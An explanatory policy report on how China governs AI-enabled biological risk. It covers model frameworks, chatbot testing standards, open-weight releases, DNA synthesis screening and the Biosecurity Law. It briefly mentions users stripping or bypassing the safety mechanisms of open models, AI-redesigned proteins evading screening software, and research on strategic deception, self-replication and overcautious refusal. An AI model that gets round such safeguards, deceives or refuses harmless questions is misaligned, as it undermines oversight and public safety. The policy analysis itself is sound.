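# How governments outside the United States and Europe regulate AI-enabled biological risk

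## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and where can a government step in?

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that an AI system makes deliberate or accidental biological harm easier to cause or more severe. The harm could range from a poisoning with a single toxin to a pandemic. Governments had rules on dangerous pathogens, the laboratories that hold them and biological weapons long before language models existed, and those rules apply whether or not AI was involved. In the past few years, some governments have added rules on AI models or on companies that make synthetic DNA to order.

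Biology is awkward to regulate because much of it is dual-use research, legitimate work whose results could also cause harm. A tool that predicts how a virus will mutate can help a vaccine maker prepare, but it can also help someone who wants the vaccine to fail. Regulators usually separate biosafety, which prevents accidents with biological agents, from biosecurity, which prevents their theft or misuse, and AI is relevant to both.

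### Two kinds of system

A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is an AI model that handles many kinds of task, including questions about biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes how such models help scientists gather and combine published information, plan experiments and find out why one failed. Somebody with bad intentions could use the same help to make up for missing training. This gain, called uplift, is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system than with other sources. Its size is disputed, though controlled studies so far show more uplift in work on a computer than at the laboratory bench.

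The risk depends largely on who is using the AI. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information but still lack practical skill, while an organised group can pool people and equipment to turn the same information into a working capability. States may gain relatively less because they are already highly capable.

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can write new stretches of genome. In a study from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). According to Chan and colleagues, no published study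 has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The fear is therefore about what design tools may be able to do in future. Steph Guerra of RAND (2026), an American research organisation, calls this danger "novelty", meaning an agent not found in nature. She lists it alongside uplift and the danger that AI helps someone get past the controls on materials.

For a regulator, the main difference between the two kinds of system is that developers can train only general-purpose models to decline dangerous requests, and that training sometimes fails. A design tool takes in biological data and returns a prediction or a design. Nothing in it represents what the user intends, so its safeguards have to be outside the model. Design tools are also easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 1,107 AI-enabled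 biological tools across 76 countries. It closely examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The sample is small, but it suggests that many developers publish such tools without first deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

General-purpose models and specialist design tools are increasingly used together. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* describes software agents that link both to automated laboratories, which lets less experienced people use tools that once needed an expert. The Hindustan Times reports an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. A law that covers only chatbots, or only design tools,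 will be poorly suited to these combined systems.

### From idea to physical agent

A person who wants to cause biological harm has to choose an agent, work out how to make it, get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. A government can step in at seven points on or around that path: training data, model release, user access, DNA orders, benchtop synthesisers, laboratories and criminal law.

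The earliest point at which a government can step in is training data, where it could require developers to exclude hazardous material, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people. Evo 2's developers did this although no law required it. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability, with modest results, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is insufficient. Such a rule also cannot withdraw data that scientists have already published, and developers in other countries may ignore it.

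When a model is ready for release, a government can require the developer to test it for dangerous abilities and to withhold or restrict it if the results are bad enough. There is no agreement on how bad the results must be, and Chan and colleagues find no standard capability thresholds. The stakes are highest for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once it is published, the developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or block a user. A rule on developers therefore has its full effect only up to the moment of release, and it does nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

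When a model stays on a company's servers, the company can control who uses it. A government could require the developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model, to verify customers, keep logs and cut off abuse. In the strict form, called managed access, the provider gives a risky tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Chan and colleagues say customer checks are inconsistent among cloud providers. Even a good check will pass a qualified person at a respectable institution who means harm, and checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

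A digital design cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule. Laboratories commonly do that by ordering synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier, who sees both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA. The law can require suppliers to check every order, or require buyers to use only suppliers that do. Microsoft ranks such checks among the most effective near-term defences. As a seller of AI, it benefits when controls fall on DNA suppliers, but the case for these checks does not depend on its opinion. Not every dangerous pathogen begins with a DNA order, however. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on American screening rules, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University observes that scientists have many other ways to alter DNA.

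Benchtop synthesisers make DNA suppliers less effective as a checkpoint, because a laboratory with one can make its own DNA without anyone outside seeing the sequence. Regulation would apply to the manufacturer, who would have to vet buyers and build in a check that stops the machine from making any sequence that has not passed. Gronvall worries about the machines already in use, which a rule on new sales would not cover.

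Older rules govern the laboratories themselves. Their operators may need a licence to hold listed pathogens, must keep them contained, and in some places must have risky experiments reviewed before starting them. Chan and colleagues would also require human approval before any safety-critical step when AI directs laboratory robots. But inspectors visit only the laboratories the state knows about. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone found them by accident.

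Criminal law has the widest reach, since it can apply even to a hobbyist with no licence, grant or employer. It forbids people to make, hold or use biological agents as weapons, and states use it to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspection system. But it works mainly through deterrence and punishment, and proof can be hard to get. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the victims' locations and found that they lay in a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times. Weapons offences also usually require intent, so they are a poor tool against a developer who publishes a risky model in good faith.

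### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening is the set of checks that a maker of synthetic DNA or RNA runs on a customer's order and identity. Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that campaigns for screening laws, defines these as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Chan and colleagues want the software to also examine the protein that the DNA encodes.

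A match does not always end the order, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want part of a dangerous virus. The supplier therefore has to verify that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, extends this check to each recipient of a flagged sequence, including end users who did not place the order. It also recommends that everyone in the chain record transfers of such sequences, so that investigators can trace them if something goes wrong. Some schemes also require the supplier to report suspicious orders to the authorities.

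Screening has two recurring practical problems, secrecy and upkeep. A company may not want to reveal an unpublished design to a supplier's software, and a list of hazards is itself sensitive. SecureDNA, a screening system, compares an order with a hazard database without revealing either to the other side. Upkeep matters because AI can produce designs that existing software misses. In October 2025, *Science* published a study which found, in computer-based tests, that screening software could miss some proteins that AI had redesigned. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before it was published. Still, a law that requires a supplier's software to be certified only once will soon be out of date.

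Most of this practice began in industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private firms wrote screening software for voluntary use. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat. In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body whose members follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. According to the founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (Bionity), members would check the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens.

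*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the consortium represents the majority of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That makes its protocol the closest thing to a global rule, though a limited one. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join the consortium, which then had 23 members, but were not required to be retested afterwards. Suppliers outside the consortium have not committed to the protocol, and they may charge less because they skip the screening.

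### Four degrees of legal force

A country that says it has DNA screening may mean a binding law, official guidance, a technical standard or voluntary commitments. Binding law obliges everyone it names, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. Official guidance sets out what a government recommends, and a company that ignores it may lose some goodwill but breaks no law. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the relevant one, ISO 20688-2:2024, which covers the production and quality control of synthesised genes. A standard is binding only when a law, a contract or a funder requires it. Voluntary commitments are promises companies choose to make, such as the consortium's protocol or the Frontier AI Safety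 Commitments, in which AI developers promised to manage severe risks from their models.

Funding conditions fall between these categories because a government can enforce a screening duty attached to research grants only against those who accept the money. A bill or proposal has no force until a legislature passes it, even if the government has announced it as an achievement. A statute that no official enforces may have less effect than a voluntary protocol that the largest suppliers follow.

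### The United States, the European Union and Britain

As of late 2026, the United States regulates synthetic DNA mainly through conditions on federal research funding. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, NTI reports. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and the bills that would cover them are still before Congress. For AI models, the US government asks developers for voluntary access. The European Union has gone further on models. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack and report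 incidents. On DNA, the EU has only a proposal, the European Commission's draft Biotech Act. The draft text in the Council of the EU's files calls national screening rules "divergent or absent". The proposal was still under debate on 7 October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house discussed it, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Britain published screening guidance in 2024 and tests advanced models at its state-run AI Security Institute. In August 2026, ministers were considering whether to make screening a legal duty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

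## What does China require of AI models that could aid biological misuse?

China's government has said plainly in non-binding guidance that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. Its binding AI rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public and barely address biology. A Chinese developer therefore has no clear biological-risk test to pass before publishing a powerful model.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

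The warning appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, has published in a new version every September since 2024. TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the CAC guided the work and that TC260 released the text with the national computer emergency response centre. Universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the drafting of the first version as a search for consensus that industry would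 accept. The framework is therefore a fair guide to what Chinese regulators and companies agree on, but readers can infer little from it about what regulators would impose on a company that objected.

Version 2.0 treats nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons together. Its drafters reason that developers train models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also look up documents while composing an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the drafters' fear that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn about the weapons and even to design, make and use them. This worry about uplift fits general-purpose models better than biological design tools.

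Version 2.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. Chan and colleagues judged such filtering insufficient on its own. A system that can look up information can also find what its training left out. Version 2.0 also recommends broader measures, including safety evaluations, traceability and emergency shutdown, which could catch biological misuse too, but only if someone decides to test for it.

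TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asked developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. To prevent weapons-making, it also asked them to remove features that people might abuse and to get better at tracing what customers ultimately use a system for. Version 2.0 mostly added a fuller explanation of how the danger arises, although Sheehan and Singer count weapons misuse among the subjects on which it advanced most.

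One proposal in version 1.0 could have mattered more than any of these. TC260 suggested that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold, and require safeguards from design through maintenance. It gave no figure for the threshold. This duty would apply to a model based on its capabilities, even if the public never used it.

Version 2.0 also grades risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The last factor suits a social media algorithm better than a biological model. A design tool with a few hundred expert users would score low for scale however dangerous its designs were, so its grade would depend on how seriously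 an assessor took the setting. TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, which would allow a health or science ministry to write a stricter scale for biology.

The second version also added a category for AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies, and a principle that people must keep control of AI. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, regards the attention to extreme risks as one of the version's most important changes. They are more cautious themselves, because version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and control of politically sensitive content has so far driven China's binding AI rules.

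TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the state news agency's website. The new material is mostly about software agents, robots and cyberattacks. The framework also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks, which could in principle include a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help.

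### From guidance to standards

None of the three versions of the framework is binding. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster.

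Some evidence suggests that TC260's framework leads to formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading AI risk. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, the framework usually leads to national standards, which lead to rules for each industry, which companies then apply to their own products.

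China can move quickly toward a mandatory standard when officials are worried, as it has with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that named loss of control as a security risk of agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. By late July the national standards authority had approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agents. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre, calls the standard the first of its kind in the world. A mandatory standard binds companies directly, unlike most Chinese standards, which are formally recommendations.

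The framework has included the weapons passage since 2024, before it covered AI agents in detail. Yet the standards on labelling, grading and AI agents are not about biological misuse. Chinese regulators know how to turn a paragraph of guidance into an obligation, so the lack of a similar standard for biological misuse seems to reflect their priorities more than any procedural obstacle.

### What the binding rules cover

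The highest-ranking rule is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not mention biology, and at most implies biological misuse as one of the risks that officials might monitor. It sets no test for developers to pass, and its practical value is as a legal basis for more specific rules.

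In practice, companies deal with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but not to research and development that a company does not make available to the public. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, but they do not name biological weapons.

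*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how to test a service for this purpose. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing, testing and evaluation of services.

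The standard centers on a list of 31 risks in training data and generated content, including subversion, separatism, pornography, several kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and harm to a person's reputation. The list does not name biological misuse. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism or extremism, danger to national security, and "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". An assessor could place instructions for making a pathogen under the last of these. But help with a laboratory method does not obviously promote terrorism or extremism, and a person seeking it has good reason not to mention ideology.

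The testing method is also poorly suited to biological risk. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. That pass mark may be reasonable for insults or inaccurate news, where harm builds up over many answers. With biological weapons, a single useful answer could matter, and a model could pass even if one in ten of its sampled answers was unacceptable. The standard does not require difficult biology questions, though companies may add them.

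Its rule on refusals has a similar weakness. Services must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. This is partly to stop overcautious companies from refusing harmless questions about Chinese history or culture. But dangerous biology questions often don't look dangerous, because a student, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same thing. Read literally, the rule favours answering such questions.

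The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt how far officials can enforce its stricter parts, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that regular professional testing was still lacking in three areas: contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and safety guardrails. Guardrails matter for biology because they make a chatbot decline dangerous requests.

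The AI ethics review measures of 2026 cover research and development as well as finished services. The industry ministry's August 2025 draft for comment required a second review, by outside experts, for three kinds of project: systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The list did not include biological weapons or biological design tools, though an ethics committee could still raise misuse when it weighed a project's general risks. If the final list is the same, a team building a protein design model would have to justify its work to its own institution but would not automatically need the outside review.

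China also has a Biosecurity Law, which governs pathogens, laboratories and biotechnology research whether or not AI plays a part.

### What developers and institutes do voluntarily

Chinese companies have made promises that go beyond these rules. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to test their models for safety and to be more open about how they manage risk. An expanded version, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, added commitments to prevent risks from frontier AI (the most capable models) and to cooperate internationally (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, said it would work with signatories on disclosure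 and testing, but a company that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment rather than a legal penalty.

The most specific Chinese thresholds are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. For biology, one of the areas the framework covers, the thresholds depend on how far a model would lower the barriers for someone trying to cause harm. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. If the model crosses a red line, which marks an unacceptable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

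The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against the framework in the same month. It reported that none had crossed a red line in any area, but it could not rule out that most were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. The framework calls for controlled deployment of yellow-zone models, which isn't possible once a model's weights are openly released, and several of the tested models were open-weight.

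The laboratory's updated risk report, published in February 2026, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but included no new biological assessment. The series' latest result on biology is therefore still the one from 2025, which covers models that developers have since surpassed.

Individual Chinese scientists have pressed the matter harder. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, the founder of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, joined other scientists in signing a statement that urged governments to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the spread of the means of biological misuse (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). A month earlier, a security studies centre at Tsinghua published a collection of essays on how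 terrorists and criminal groups could misuse AI and how governments could respond (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, 2026). The collection grew out of talks in Munich with American and European institutes. These scholars are well connected, but neither text creates a duty for any Chinese company.

### Open-weight releases

Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open-weight models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few individuals own the hardware to run a model that large, but a hosting company or a well-funded group could run it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, presents the release as a national achievement and says Kimi K3 has more parameters than any other open-source model.

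Senior officials take much the same view. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, praised the open models of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He said downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion worldwide, according to the National Engineering Research Centre for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心). Free models spread Chinese technology abroad and help Chinese firms build products cheaply. A government that wants both has little incentive to slow releases because of a biological danger that nobody has yet seen materialise.

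China's own standards experts are more worried about open models. In version 2.0 they warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how flaws pass from one model to the next. TC260 was more direct a year later in version 3.0, which says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. Version 3.0 also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit rules that a company sets in private. Easier auditing is a real advantage of open models, but it does little against biological misuse, where the worry is that a user has switched off the safeguards.

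How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. If that still holds, a dangerous biological ability that first appears in a closed American model, behind filters and customer checks, could be in an open model within about twelve months. Withholding one model would then delay access only briefly unless other developers held back too, which is one reason a government may hesitate to restrain its own companies first. Outlook India reports that Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

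No Chinese rule clearly stops an open-weight release on biological grounds. The registration system applies to services, and the 2025 standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface. Posting a file of weights on a public website does not meet that definition. Moonshot has to register a chatbot that it offers to the Chinese public, but a refusal would block only the chatbot, not withdraw weights that had already been released. The standard also has rules for models that run on a user's own device, including security updates when the device goes online. Those rules depend on the provider staying connected to the product, and someone running a modified copy does not need to keep that connection.

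Export control is the more promising route. TC260 noted in version 1.0 that anyone who supplies models or algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities notify it, that the item may be used to develop weapons of mass destruction or for terrorism. On paper, this could cover a model with strong biological abilities. But the law sets no capability threshold for AI, and it is unclear how licensing based on buyers and end uses would apply to a model that anyone can download for free. Export controls also would not address misuse inside China.

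Officials can also privately ask a company to delay releasing such a model. The company would probably agree, because the CAC supervises its other products and it depends on the regulator's goodwill. Outsiders could not easily detect such a request, and developers cannot plan for unwritten criteria.

A general AI Law could supply the missing rule. Jiang Yi said in July that the government would speed up work on one and would balance development with security. Legislators could base the rule on the registration threshold in version 1.0, but they would need to apply it to the release of weights as well as to services, and to include biological ability in the testing.

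## How does China control pathogens, laboratories and synthetic DNA?

China controls biological laboratories much more tightly than AI models. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 15 April 2021, bars private individuals from setting up pathogen laboratories and requires organisations to get approval or file details before starting riskier research. The law is less clear about designs that exist only on a computer. It also does not expressly require companies to screen DNA orders, although some large Chinese suppliers do so voluntarily.

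### From SARS to a national security law

Until the early 2000s, Chinese biosecurity policy dealt mostly with infectious disease, quarantine and farming, according to a report from the Asia Centre for Health Security, a think tank at the National University of Singapore. The 2003 SARS outbreak exposed weaknesses in disease surveillance, laboratory procedures and emergency coordination. In November 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on pathogen laboratories, the *病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例*, which officials still use alongside the newer law.

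In April 2014 Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" view of national security, which treats threats in different fields as connected. The Asia Centre's report says this doctrine formally made biosecurity a core part of national security. That date may be too early, because in a speech of 14 February 2020, reproduced in a collection from Sichuan University, Xi was still telling a Communist Party commission that China must bring biosecurity into its national security system. He also asked for a biosecurity law as soon as possible. Officials probably took their framework from the doctrine and their urgency from COVID-19. Legislators already had a bill by the time of the speech. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, lists coverage of it from October 2019 on its page *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The legislature passed the bill in October 2020.

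The doctrine's influence shows in the law's broad scope. In the National People's Congress' official translation, the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) defines biosecurity as a condition in which the state can deal with dangerous biological agents, biotechnology develops soundly, and people and ecosystems are safe. The World Health Organization's far narrower definition concerns the theft, loss or misuse of biological material. China's law covers epidemics, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories and bioterrorism, but also invasive species, drug-resistant microbes and the export of human genetic samples.

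A Chinese announcement about stronger biosecurity may therefore have nothing to do with weapons or AI. For example, Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* describes rules that require government approval before anyone ships Chinese tissue samples abroad or uses them in research with foreign partners. The article mentions a smuggling ring that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples, many of them from pregnant women. Officials were worried about foreigners obtaining Chinese genetic data.

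### What the law controls

The National Security Commission, headed by President Xi, sets biosecurity strategy. Below it, a coordination mechanism brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the military. The health commission oversees laboratory biosafety, the agriculture ministry handles animal and plant disease, and the science ministry is responsible for biotechnology guidelines. The police and the state security ministry help handle suspected attacks. Under the National People's Congress' text, inspectors may enter premises, copy records and seize equipment.

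The law does not name the CAC, which supervises chatbots, as a member, and the Asia Centre does not list it as a lead institution. The agencies are free to work together, but neither the CAC nor the health commission has a clear duty to check whether a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

The law classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture or the environment. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. Before starting, it must assess the risks, prepare an emergency plan, and either obtain approval or file the project with the authorities. Researchers at every risk level must watch for changes in risk as a project develops.

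Ministries have to write the standards and lists used to sort projects into these classes. The science ministry issued measures on research safety in 2017, the *生物技术研究开发安全管理办法*, and published draft regulations for comment in March 2019. The Asia Centre's report lists the regulations among the rules already in place, but its footnote cites the 2019 draft. If the ministry never finished the regulations, some researchers may be classifying their work with guidance older than the law.

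China classifies pathogens on a separate scale of four groups, with the first being the most dangerous. A 2006 list gives the laboratory safety level that each human pathogen requires. Even a high-level laboratory needs approval from provincial or national authorities before it experiments on a highly dangerous microbe, and its director must approve everyone who enters. The National People's Congress' text also bars individuals from experimenting on pathogens on their own account, which rules out home laboratories.

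Equipment and biological agents on the government's control lists must be traceable. Anyone who buys or imports them has to register and report the purchase, and individuals may not own them. A benchtop synthesiser would be an obvious candidate for such a list. Adding it would give regulators a record of every lawful sale and make it illegal for hobbyists to keep one.

The penalties vary a great deal. These are the main administrative ones in the National People's Congress' 2020 text:

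| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology work that the state prohibits | Fine of 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan; bans of ten years to life for the people responsible |
| Research that breaks national safety norms | Warning and a possible fine of 20,000–200,000 yuan |
| Unregistered purchase of listed items, or an individual holding them or running a pathogen laboratory | Warning, confiscation of gains and a possible fine of 100,000–1 million yuan |
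| Unapproved experiment on a highly dangerous pathogen | Order to stop and to destroy or hand over the pathogen, with a warning; dismissals if the consequences are serious |
| Foreign organisation collecting Chinese human genetic material | Fine of 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan |

Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million, which would hurt a small company but not a large one. The law's lightest penalty, a warning with no fine, is for unapproved pathogen experiments, while a foreign organisation that collects genetic samples must pay at least a million yuan. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges in either case. The legislature amended the law in April 2024, but NPC Observer notes that the official English version is still the one from 2020. At least one responsibility has changed since 2020, as the health commission has replaced the science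 ministry in approving human genetic research.

### Does the law reach work on a computer?

The law may cover a scientist who uses software to redesign a viral protein but never makes it, depending largely on how broadly "biotechnology research" is read. In the National People's Congress' translation, the law defines the term as activities such as "recognizing, transforming, synthesizing and using" living things. "Recognizing" presumably means studying them. On a broad reading, the scientist is studying a virus, so her institution is responsible for the project's safety and she must identify its risk class before she continues.

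The law can also be read narrowly. A protein is not a living thing, and she has neither transformed nor synthesised one. Most of the law's detailed duties concern physical matters such as laboratory levels, waste and experimental animals. It defines "biological factors" as animals, plants, microorganisms, toxins and other active substances, which would not include a file containing a genetic sequence.

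The broad reading seems stronger when a laboratory intends to make what it designs, because the computer work is then the first stage of a project that it must classify anyway. The reading is much weaker for a software company with no laboratory. The law does not specify which reading is correct, so a careful developer would have to ask the ministry.

Releasing a biological design tool is even harder to fit into the law, because a developer who posts a model online buys no listed equipment and holds no pathogen. The ban on helping others "in any way" to develop biological weapons could apply to someone who knowingly gives a design to a would-be attacker, but it is hard to apply to a university team that publishes a model openly in the hope that vaccine researchers will use it.

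Officials do have powers they could use to regulate AI models. Article 62 requires ministries to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology usable for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and "technology" is broad enough to include a powerful design tool. Article 63 requires them to monitor the import, export, transfer and release of such technology. Ministries may also review any major activity in biology that could affect national security. But these provisions are all addressed to the government, so developers have nothing to comply with under them until a ministry lists a type of model and says what its developer must do.

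The law's definition of human genetic resources includes information as well as tissue. Anyone who gives such information to a foreign organisation must first notify the government and give it a copy. This rule would apply to a company that sent Chinese patients' genomes abroad to train a model. The law has no equivalent rule for the genomes of dangerous viruses, which are more useful to someone planning an attack.

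The State Council's regulation on new biomedical technologies (*生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例*), in force since 1 May 2026, governs clinical research on new medical techniques that act on human cells and molecules. The regulation could apply to an AI-designed therapy once doctors test it on patients, but not to the software used to design it.

### Synthetic DNA

As of the second half of 2026, China had no national mandate for synthesis screening, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. A 2025 review of gene synthesis screening by Wang Leifan, Sun Tao and Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University also found that no national law clearly required suppliers or equipment makers to check customers and orders.

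Some of the largest companies screen voluntarily. BGI Bio-Solutions, part of the genomics group BGI, joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2017. GenScript is also a member, and both have committed to the consortium's screening protocol. ChinaTalk points out that the consortium relies on membership fees and goodwill, so it cannot compel other companies to join or punish members that cheat.

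The best evidence on the rest of the industry comes from a survey that Tianjin University's biosafety centre finished in March 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a talk by one of the review's co-authors, put the Chinese DNA synthesis market at 0.9 billion yuan in the 2023 financial year, about an eighth of the world market of 7.16 billion. ChinaTalk says that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. The two figures may not be comparable, because Chinese companies' sales abroad might not count towards the Chinese market. Still, they suggest that China has many small suppliers, which would be the hardest for a regulator to inspect.

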